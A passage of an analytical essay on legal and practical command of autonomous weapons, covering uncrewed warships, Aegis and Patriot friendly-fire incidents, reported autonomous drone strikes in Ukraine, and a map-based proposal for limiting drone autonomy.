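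That reason is not evidence that these mines have become less dangerous to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. At least 84 per cent were civilians, according to Global Rift, whose figure also includes victims of other explosives left over from war. The five states have changed their view of how much they need the weapon, and perhaps of how much risk to civilians they would accept to have it.

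Ukraine is still a member but says it has suspended the convention for the duration of the war. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign to ban mines, calls this unlawful under the treaty. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but not if the state is at war by then, so the drafters evidently foresaw that members under attack would want their mines back. The ban is a decision made in advance, and Ukraine now regrets it in just the circumstances it was meant for. A state can't release itself from the ban as easily as a competent patient can revoke an advance directive, because the directive concerns only the patient's own body, while the state made its promise to other states, and largely for the sake of civilians.

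### Who commands an empty ship?

The law on warships covers who may give the order in much more detail than the rules on mines, which barely address it. Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries the marks of its nationality. It must be commanded by a commissioned officer whose name is on the official service list and manned by a crew under regular armed forces discipline.

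These requirements go back to privateers, private ships that governments licensed to plunder enemy trade. States gave up privateering in 1856 and then needed a way to tell a naval vessel from a private one. The distinction still matters because, as *From technology to law* explains, only warships have belligerent rights at sea, the rights to attack enemy forces and to stop and search merchant ships. Warships are also immune from other states' authority, and an attack on one may entitle its state to fight back in self-defence. If an uncrewed vessel can't be a warship, its state may still use it as a weapon, but the vessel has none of these rights.

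In *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms* (2022), Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie ask whether the phrase "under the command" limits how autonomous a vessel or aircraft may be. They apply the Vienna Convention's method for interpreting treaties. The phrase's ordinary meaning doesn't settle the question, because militaries have understood it in different ways, and neither does its original context or the purpose of the treaties that use it. They therefore turn to the drafting history and to what states have done since. They conclude that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, and that the test is whether the system is fulfilling the commander's intent.

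Devitt takes the idea of an "adequate connection" from an article by Liivoja and colleagues. Liivoja and colleagues hold that this connection can exist even when the commander is "physically and temporally separated" from the device, but they allow that this may not be true for every device or in every circumstance.

It is easy to accept that an officer can command a vessel from far away, because, as Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja (2020) point out in *AI and Machine Learning Symposium*, senior commanders are almost always far from many of the units that carry out their orders. Separation in time is harder to reconcile with command. An admiral keeps command of a submarine that dives and stops transmitting, but its captain, also a commissioned officer, is on board and can decide what the admiral would want. An uncrewed vessel that has gone silent has no such officer on board.

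The test of intent makes more sense if it depends on whether the officer had good reason to expect the vessel to carry out the intent, not on whether the vessel did so. Otherwise a vessel would leave its officer's command whenever it did something the officer didn't want, and nobody says that about a crewed ship whose helmsman misunderstands an order. Officers also have no intent about situations they never considered. If the order for Devitt's survey vehicle had not mentioned stranded ships, one could not tell from the order whether sailing past one fulfilled the commander's intent.

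### How much a machine may learn

In their 2020 article, Massingham and colleagues rank vessels by how far their behaviour depends on instructions. A remotely controlled vessel poses no great difficulty, because an operator directs its movements from elsewhere. They think the same is arguably true of a vessel that acts only as military personnel have programmed it to, since the instructions limit what it can do. They are less sure about a vessel that learns from its surroundings, and ask whether it would be enough for a member of the armed forces to supervise the learning. They argue that a vessel with enough autonomy would no longer be under an officer's command and would therefore cease to be a warship.

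They don't specify where that point lies, and neither do the military definitions they examine. Australia, New Zealand and Denmark all count some "preprogrammed" or "automated" craft as military aircraft. They require a member of the armed forces to be in command, but set no apparent limit on the craft's autonomy. A 2013 expert manual on air and missile warfare requires that people under armed forces discipline do the preprogramming. How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as programming. Civilian engineers at a manufacturer may write the navigation and targeting software, while an officer enters only the route, the dates and the permitted targets. Almost any vessel could qualify if entering the mission is enough, however little the officer knew about the software, but few would if people under armed forces discipline had to write all of it.

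Wood's argument also leaves out weapons that learn in the field. An officer who can't foresee how a vessel that learns will behave has trouble giving it meaningful orders.

### Objections to the absent commander

*From technology to law* makes the fullest case against uncrewed warships. It accepts that an officer ashore can command a vessel while guiding or supervising it, since no ordinary definition of "command" requires the commander and the commanded to be in the same place. But it argues that the officer is no longer in command when out of the loop, because the AI would then have to be the commanding officer, and only a person can hold a commission.

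This objection is hasty because it assumes that whoever makes the decisions on board must be the commander, which Liivoja and colleagues dispute. They hold that the commander is the officer who sent the vessel out and set its orders, and that the software, like an autopilot, doesn't need a commission. The objection would be stronger against a vessel that set its own mission, because its decisions could no longer count as carrying out an officer's orders.

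The article's other objection is stronger. Article 29 requires a crew as well as a commander, and the article interprets "manned by a crew" to mean that people must be on board. If that interpretation is correct, a vessel with nobody aboard would not be a warship, even if Liivoja and colleagues are right about command.

Article 29 never uses the words "on board", which supports this reading but doesn't compel it. Marine Technology News' *Uncrewed Boats Are Changing the Way Wars Are Fought at Sea* (2023) argues that the drafters took a human crew for granted. They aimed to keep naval crews under state oversight and military discipline, and a disciplined team ashore could serve that aim equally well.

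That reply suits a vessel that stays in contact better than one that doesn't. A team that steers a ship by radio is doing a crew's work from another place. When the ship is out of contact for three weeks, the team can do nothing for it, and it is hard to say that they are manning it. Anyone who wants to call such a vessel a warship would have to argue that preparing it beforehand can count as manning it, just as giving it orders beforehand can count as commanding it. The purpose of the rule, state control over those who use force, might support that argument, though the word "manned" hardly does.

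Putting a few people on board would not necessarily clarify a vessel's legal status or who is responsible for its actions. *From technology to law* holds that a crew who only operated the guns could be enough to make a sea drone a warship. US Navy officers writing on Lawfare ask what would follow if a civilian mariner sailed on an otherwise uncrewed military vessel, and whether having someone aboard who could override its preset orders would change the distant commanding officer's responsibility. It would probably be fair to hold the officer less responsible for harm that resulted from an override, and the person aboard more responsible for failing to override when it was plainly necessary. A directive for such a vessel would therefore have to state who may override it and when.

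### What navies and states say

The United States has gone furthest in accepting uncrewed warships. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations says that neither the commanding officer nor the crew has to be on board. The handbook's 2022 edition describes uncrewed systems as able to "operate independently as a ship", according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. The Newport Manual of 2025, a guide to the law of naval warfare, also says that warships may be autonomous.

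Britain's Ministry of Defence took a similar view in evidence to the House of Lords in 2021. It argued that states should accept that Article 29 applies to uncrewed military vessels, because the article makes the state responsible for its warships and for disciplining those who operate them. On this argument, warship status carries duties as well as rights. The House of Lords noted that no international rules covered the question and left it open.

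Other states have committed themselves to less. Australia classifies remote and autonomous systems as "naval vessels", a wider category than warships. Ukraine, which reportedly sank three Russian naval vessels in 2024 with its MAGURA sea drones, usually calls them naval drones or weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has ever registered them as ships. The Newport Manual also treats remotely controlled boats packed with explosives as weapons. *From technology to law* objects that it makes no difference under Article 29 whether a vessel is expendable, and raises the concern that states will classify their drones however they like. But it is hard to see why a boat built only to blow up against a ship should have the rights of a frigate. RSIS, a Singapore institute for international studies, suggests classifying sea drones case by case, which navies will probably do anyway.

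### What an absent commander owes

Together, these rules require a named authority, a time limit, precautions for other people and a safe way to fail when a commander is absent, but no single treaty requires all four. The warship rule requires an officer whose name is on a list but does not limit how long an order lasts. Hague Convention VIII requires warnings and requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after control over them is lost, but it does not require a record of who ordered the minefield. A state could currently send out an armed vessel and call it a warship, gaining a warship's rights while avoiding the limits on mines.

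*From technology to law* proposes that states make new law extending the 1907 rule, which would close part of this gap. An uncrewed sea drone would have to neutralise itself within an hour of its operator losing control or oversight, and a fully autonomous one would have to do much the same after losing contact with headquarters. A drone on a one-way attack would have to become harmless if it missed, like a torpedo.

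An hour is a good limit on radio silence for a boat full of explosives in busy water. Navies will object that it rules out any armed mission that depends on long silence, and that an enemy could disarm the whole fleet by jamming the radio for an hour. A limit that varied with civilian traffic might be easier to defend, both for these boats and for attack drones on land. In the invented example, there was a 2 per cent chance that a protected ship would enter the area within an hour. In a nearly empty ocean, where one such ship passed every 5,000 hours, the chance would take about four days to reach 2 per cent.

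"Harmless" would also need a new definition for large uncrewed ships. A mine is harmless once it can't explode, but a large ship that has locked its guns and shut down its engine can still drift across a shipping lane at night and cause a collision. It would therefore need orders to stay lit, visible and able to steer out of the way after its permission to fight had ended.

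## Air defence: Aegis and Patriot

The people who command an air defence system are usually at its consoles when it fires, but they may still have too little time for a considered decision. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears over the horizon 24 kilometres away reaches the ship in 80 seconds. At three times that speed, it takes 27. Crews therefore make some decisions beforehand, and have done so for decades. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire by themselves, under human supervision, against attacks that come with little warning.

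### How a crew instructs Aegis

Aegis is a combat system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, says Aegis can automate critical tasks when speed is essential. The crew control this automation through rules called doctrine statements. Each statement lists criteria, such as a contact's speed, height, direction and identity, and sets how much the system may do by itself when a contact meets them. Identity depends partly on "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's equipment answers automatically with a code. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a general specification for ship combat system manuals, describes a similar function, in which people enter doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions".

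Navies keep their real statements secret, so the three in this table are invented.

| Criteria | What the system does | Where the human is |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a civilian code and is climbing along an air route | Shows the contact to the crew and blocks automatic fire | In the loop |
| Unidentified, approaching, below 10,000 feet and within 30 miles | Prepares a shot and waits for approval | In the loop |
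| Faster than 500 knots, below 200 feet, heading for the ship, no friendly reply | Fires unless an operator stops it | On the loop, or nearly out of it if the operator has only seconds |

A ship could have all three active at once, so whether Aegis has a human in the loop depends on which statement a contact triggers. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) points out that an Aegis commander selects among doctrines that mix levels of autonomy for different threats, rather than approving every intercept. It treats this as a partial model for drones, but notes that the approach suits a warship because the ship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has many people for each machine.

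The third statement would probably be safe in the middle of an ocean, where almost nothing except a missile flies so low and fast towards a ship. It would be much more dangerous near an aircraft carrier whose jets were returning low over the water. The crew may need to withdraw a statement only because the ship has moved, and somebody on board has to notice this in time.

### Iran Air Flight 655

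On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the sensor data that the ship's computers recorded with what the crew remembered. The two accounts diverge after about three minutes.

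| Minutes after detection | What the ship's data showed | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, giving a civilian code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | Still only the civilian code | An operator saw a military code and reported an F-14 fighter |
| 4 | Climbing through 7,000 feet | The captain planned to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
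| 5 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain decided to wait |
| 6 | Climbing from 11,000 to 12,000 feet | Operators began reporting that it was descending |
| 7 | Nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing | The captain turned the firing key |

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used, and the operator had left the IFF query aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. The reports of a descent are harder to explain, but one officer may have confused the aircraft's height with its distance. Navy medical staff also suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort what they see to fit what they expect.

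They had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books fell off the desks. The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and spent most of that time on the boats. One officer stood up and told him the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

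Aegis worked as designed. The investigators wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he "might not have engaged". But the large displays in front of him did not show altitude, which the crew had to read from a smaller screen and pass on by voice. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Crowe, recommended redesigning the displays.

The system was in its most cautious mode, in which nothing would happen until a person turned a key. By then the crew had misidentified the aircraft, and the air warfare officer had passed on reports of a descent without looking at his screen. An automatic rule that required the aircraft to be low or descending would not have matched Flight 655. But a machine told to carry out the plan that Rogers announced in the fourth minute would have fired at 20 miles. Rogers waited about two more minutes, long enough to discover the mistake if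 anyone had checked the aircraft's height.

The rules set in advance also deserve more of the blame than the inquiry gave them. After Iraq mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, American commanders received revised rules making clear that they need not wait to be shot at. In practice, an approaching aircraft had to show that it was harmless. The airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency the ship was using, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, so his silence was poor evidence of hostility. The investigators nevertheless found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly, and recommended keeping them. The public version of their report deletes most of the rules and leaves the section on combat systems doctrine blank, so outsiders can't tell which automatic reactions were active that morning.

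The inquiry recommended no disciplinary action. General Crist, who headed US Central Command, sent a private letter of censure to the air warfare officer, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

### Patriot and the Tornado

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who has more than 35 years' experience as an air defence specialist and engineering psychologist, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Safeguard's users would also have accepted high risks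 in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence a decision. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles and, in Hawley's view, came to trust it too much.

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery queried the aircraft's identity and got no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

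According to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a human approved the shot. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributory causes. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that the crew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identity check, possibly because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Whoever planned the Tornado's route had not allowed for the range of the Patriot batteries.

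The worst failure was arguably in the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. In Wood's terms, somebody had set the limits without using knowledge of the place. The self-defence rules were also too weak to prevent the mistake. Once the computer had misclassified the aircraft, the crew's approval added almost nothing, because they had little other information. The crew could have waited, and the inquiry found that the computer would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system.

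The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters, not that Patriot fired by itself. FlightGlobal reported that the missing equipment restricted the battery to "autonomous mode" and that this led the system to misclassify the aircraft. The inquiry instead found that the classification criteria came from the computer's programming, though better communications would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

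### The order that fired a missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left the Patriot system in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, because they wanted a second check before any Patriot could fire. The risk to friendly aircraft remained. Within days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, without killing anyone.

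On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. With the launchers ready and a target on the screen, the system fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker, searched for the nonexistent missile and probably found a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Nathan White, who according to The Register (2004) was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

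Both the choice of automatic mode and the hold meant to make it safer failed here. When an automatic weapon is on hold, the order that releases the hold becomes the order to fire, whatever the person giving it intends, so the hold doesn't put a human back in the loop in the ordinary sense. This arrangement was not unique to Patriot, since the Vincennes had one of its close-in guns in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. The tactical director may have had the standing to order an engagement, but he did not know that he was ordering one. If authorisation requires some understanding of what the machine will do, nobody authorised the shot that killed White.

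An Army board recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director because it thought there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded by forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that getting permission is often impractical against ballistic missiles and that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, but by luck no more missiles came.

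Both aircraft were among only 11 targets that Patriot engaged during the invasion, so 18 per cent of its engagements hit friendly aircraft. Army investigators called this unacceptable. Yet coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,000 flights. The 18 per cent figure is high partly because there were few enemy missiles to engage. With 900 missiles instead of nine and the same two mistakes, it would have been 0.2 per cent. A commander deciding whether to allow automatic fire therefore needs to know how many missiles and friendly aircraft to expect, as well as how accurate the system is.

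### Has the operator's control become nominal?

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines the automated features of 28 air defence systems and several well-known failures, including Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that 89 states operate air defences, so habits formed in operating them could spread widely. Their thesis, as Bode summarises it, is that decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control over particular uses of force. The danger is that states will then treat what an air defence operator does as an acceptable standard for other weapons.

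Patriot's history gives them a good deal of support. Hawley writes that the American requirement for "positive human control" has never had a clear definition, and that in practice people claim to satisfy it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The general who asked for his help after 2003 described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Devitt treats machines that are too slow to supervise and machines that are too fast as separate problems, but a Patriot crew faces both in one shift. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 it had barely lengthened their training, and similar mistakes still occurred when tests did not follow the script.

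The Vincennes fits the thesis less well. Rogers had real control, because he postponed the shot once and could have done so again. The crew believed each other when the machine's information was better. That is nearly the opposite of the Tornado case, where automation bias, or undue trust in a machine, seems to have played a part.

Failures are also a biased sample, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew correctly holds its fire. Scharre points out that operators stopped Patriot after each mistake in 2003. The conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred, and a version that no human could stop might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. He thinks this matters because a thousand copies of a program may well all make the same mistake, which a thousand different people are unlikely to do. An operator who can't prevent the first wrong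 shot may still prevent the second, which is less control than Asaro or Article 36 asked for but more than nominal control.

### Blame and the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem, in which the human closest to a complex system takes the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Devitt's "cooked apple" is in much the same position as that person.

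In the F/A-18 case, the board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, although other people had chosen the automatic mode, devised the standby arrangement and decided how much to train him. The Tornado inquiry found that the battery's crew had followed the rules, and instead criticised the criteria, the doctrine and the planning.

After Flight 655 was shot down, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the crew, not Aegis, was at fault. This was largely right, since the data were correct and the crew misreported them, but it left out the people who had designed displays that didn't show altitude. Nobody on the ship was formally punished, so the problem was less that the wrong person was blamed than that no American had to answer for 290 deaths. That outcome doesn't easily fit a theory about unfair blame, and it was surely worse for the victims' families.

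### The case for deciding beforehand

Defenders of automated air defence reply that requiring a human to approve each shot may make the defence worse. An article on War on the Rocks, a website about defence and foreign policy, gives ship self-defence as a case where having a human in the loop works less well. Hawley agrees about large ballistic missile attacks, which could overwhelm operators who insisted on making or closely checking every decision. Leaving the decision to the last moment does little to respect human judgment if the missiles then hit the ship.

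They can add that the targets are unusually simple. A missile is fast, heads for what it is meant to hit and has nobody on board. Shooting it down seldom requires anyone to weigh civilian lives against military gain, except where debris may fall on people. This is a strong argument for automatic fire at missiles, but it assumes that the system identifies missiles correctly. A ban on autonomous weapons that exempted missile defence would not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because Patriot had classified both as missiles.

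The simplicity depends as much on the surroundings as on the target. The US Department of Defense's inquiry noted that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean. At least 18 commercial air routes crossed the Persian Gulf, covering half its navigable waters. Patriot's automatic mode had likewise been designed for the edge of space. Both systems were used in far more crowded surroundings than the empty ones they suited.

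In June 2025, American and Qatari Patriot crews defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles. The main danger there was firing too late. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crews had about two minutes to succeed or fail. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg had faced a different problem over the Red Sea six months earlier, when it had to distinguish threats from its own side's aircraft. It mistakenly shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was accompanying. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived.

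Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the US military certify such systems before awarding a contract, to establish where each can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail. A reviewer might well have questioned Patriot's worldwide missile criteria, or an automatic mode borrowed from a nuclear defence system. But the certificate would describe the system as tested, and the standby arrangement that led to White's death was improvised during a war. Crews would need to test such changes too, even if only by asking the person who will give the order what the system will do next.

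## Autonomous attack drones in Ukraine and authorisation by map

When Aegis or Patriot fires automatically, the intended target is usually a missile. Some of the drones that Russia and Ukraine are testing attack people and vehicles that no human has selected, in areas where civilians may still live. The ICRC (2026) writes that armed forces have generally used autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, often under human supervision, but have recently begun to loosen these limits.

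### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a test in eastern Ukraine two years earlier. Its source, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut with a "Terminator mode" switched on, then searched for targets and attacked them with no radio link or video feed. Soldiers later flew piloted drones over the area to see what the ten had hit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

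In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* noted that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence of the test. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because officially it has no such weapons in service. The word "Confirmed" in the headline of Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* is therefore too strong.

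Even if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the death toll is uncertain. The later flights could show who was dead, but not necessarily which weapon had killed them, and both armies were fighting over the area. No more than about three of the ten drones seem to have hit anything. The others may have crashed, missed or found no target. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. That would explain why the test was not repeated, but nobody has published the results.

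The order apparently specified little more than a place. Wilkins quotes Kokhanovskyy more fully as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". None of the reports mentions a time limit, a list of permitted targets, or a way to spare a wounded soldier or a civilian. If the drones would have attacked anything they detected, the order could be lawful only if the commander had excellent reason to believe that no protected person was in the area or could enter it.

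Nobody has said publicly who gave the order. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stage. If these rules applied in 2024, either somebody granted an exception or the test broke the rules.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage. They believe that operators programmed a drone to fly to the petrol station and that its software then chose what to hit there, such as a propane tank. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts think these were the first deaths Russia has caused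 without a human in the loop.

Some of the evidence shows only that nobody was steering the drone. It had a camera but no antenna, and none of the drones in its group of about six was transmitting. The same could be true of drones flying to fixed coordinates. The drone also carried a small Nvidia computer. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington think tank, calls the Nvidia chips the best proof that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*. But a computer like this can be used for navigation or for selecting targets.

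The software is better evidence. The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could examine the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read its code, which they say showed the kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. The drone could therefore probably select a target. But the findings come from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters wreckage from two similar drones, but the article does not show the remains of the one that killed the three civilians.

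The drone's choice of target is less likely to have caused the deaths. According to Digi.no, the drone crashed into a wall on its way to the petrol station and the debris killed the victims. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. In both accounts, it never reached a propane tank. If it had flown properly, it would have blown up a tank at a petrol station in a city, which might have killed more people.

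People therefore made the most important choice, which was to attack the petrol station. Unless the station was supplying troops or had some other military use, it was a civilian object, and attacking it would have been just as unlawful if a pilot had chosen the tank. The case is good evidence that a poorly tested drone is dangerous in a city, but because people chose the station, it is weaker evidence against letting machines select targets than the headlines suggest.

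### Guidance and selection

Reports about "AI drones" often conflate several things that software can do. Weapons have long been able to navigate on their own. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russian long-range weapons, notes that in the 1980s American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Drones in Ukraine can also follow a target after the operator has locked on to it. Meduza reports that, until recently, this was the only large-scale use of machine vision.

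| What the software does | What people have already chosen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finds its way | The exact point to hit | Tomahawk cruise missile |
| Follows a target | The particular truck or tank | Drone that loses its link after the pilot has locked on |
| Picks a target at one site | The site and the types of object | Zaporizhzhia drone, if the Ukrainian findings are right |
| Picks targets across an area | The area | Bakhmut test, as Kokhanovskyy describes it |

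The machine selects the target only in the last two rows, and even there people have done part of the choosing. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that target selection in military doctrine is a process that narrows the pool of candidates in stages. On this view, it matters how many candidates are left when people stop choosing. At Zaporizhzhia the remaining candidates may have been a few tanks at one petrol station, while near Bakhmut they included anyone and anything in the area.

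Autonomous guidance is easy to confuse with autonomous target selection in news from the front. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that had autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can also find and select targets. This doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv selected their own targets. According to Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, the country is testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that do select their own. Meduza wrote in August that no deaths from those tests had yet been reported.

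Fedorov wants to go much further. Kramer reports in *Enter the killer robots* that Fedorov, while still minister, called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said they would protect the countries that had them. His aides said the technology was then mostly identifying military equipment, not soldiers. This limit matters because a tank is nearly always a lawful target, whereas a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. But the aides were describing practice at the time, which Ukraine could change with new software.

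### Why people can't approve every strike

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that approving each strike requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention available. All three are often missing in Ukraine.

The link between operator and drone fails because both armies jam radio signals. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make any movement close to suicidal. Inside it, an operator often loses contact with a drone in the last few hundred metres before the target. If the software then completes the attack, the operator has no part in it after the lock-on. A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes ten seconds to cover 300 metres, and someone may step out of a doorway in that time.

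Ukraine is also short of time and people. Operators say targets can come faster than they can meaningfully review them. An American defence official quoted in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* expected Ukraine to make about 500,000 small attack drones a month in 2026, or more than 16,000 a day. Many will never reach a target, but Ukraine evidently can't give each one a pilot, a second observer and several minutes for undisturbed review. It plans to have fewer operators, each supervising more drones.

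A human can still approve a fibre-optic drone's actions despite radio jamming, because its video and commands travel through a thin cable that it unreels as it flies. Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* reports that Russia was faster to produce such drones in large numbers and that Ukraine was trying to catch up. The cable's length limits the drone's range, and the drone still needs an operator, so using a cable doesn't ease the shortage of people.

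Carey accepts that approval can still work over a cable or in a quiet sector, but concludes that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is "worse than none at all", because a person approving in a hurry merely signs off on the machine's judgment. This goes too far, since the failure of approval in some places is no reason to give it up where it can be done carefully. His more modest claim, that armies need another main safeguard where approval fails, is much easier to accept.

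### Carey's map

Carey would move the human decision from the strike to two earlier choices. One is the "program", meaning everything the machine has been told before it acts, including which types of target it may attack and how much it may do alone. The other is a map of where and when each program may run. He argues that both are needed because a drone may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy territory on one flight. No single program suits all three, and nobody can send the drone a new one while its signal is jammed.

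The proposal has five steps:

1. Testers certify how well each type of drone can carry out each program.
2. The commander divides the map into cells and classifies each by its risk to civilians and friendly troops.
3. The commander sets an upper limit on autonomy in each cell, for a fixed period. A drone may act alone there only if its certificate is good enough.
4. The crew loads the map and the times before launch. The drone then changes program by itself as it crosses a line or as the clock reaches a set time.
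5. If it leaves the permitted area or the period ends, it drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new permission.

Armies already do something similar when they open "kill boxes", areas where aircraft may attack more freely for a set time, and when they mark places where nobody may fire. Carey adds a limit on autonomy to these tools. The map is a standing arrangement that many drones can share, unlike Wood's limits, which a deployer works out for one launch.

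Here is an invented example. A commander opens a cell to drones that attack armoured vehicles on their own between 2 and 4 a.m. A farmhouse with a family in it stands outside, and the commander decides that a drone's position must be accurate to within 250 metres for it to act alone in the cell. The drone has to fly 20 kilometres through jamming, and its navigation error grows by 2 per cent of the distance flown:

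0.02 × 20 km = 0.4 km = 400 m

The position error exceeds the margin by 150 metres, so the drone is not allowed to act alone there. It could be over the farmhouse while its computer places it inside the cell, and it would then be acting where it has no permission. The commander could launch from within 12.5 kilometres, where the error is at most 250 metres. The drone could also correct its position on the way by matching its camera images to stored pictures of the ground, if it is certified to do this reliably at night.

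Another option is to keep the cell but let the drone attack only when it is at least 400 metres inside the boundary. If the cell is a square with sides of 2 kilometres, that leaves a square with sides of 1.2 kilometres, or 36 per cent of the area. All of this assumes that 2 per cent is close to the worst error. If it is the average, many flights will drift further and the commander needs a larger margin.

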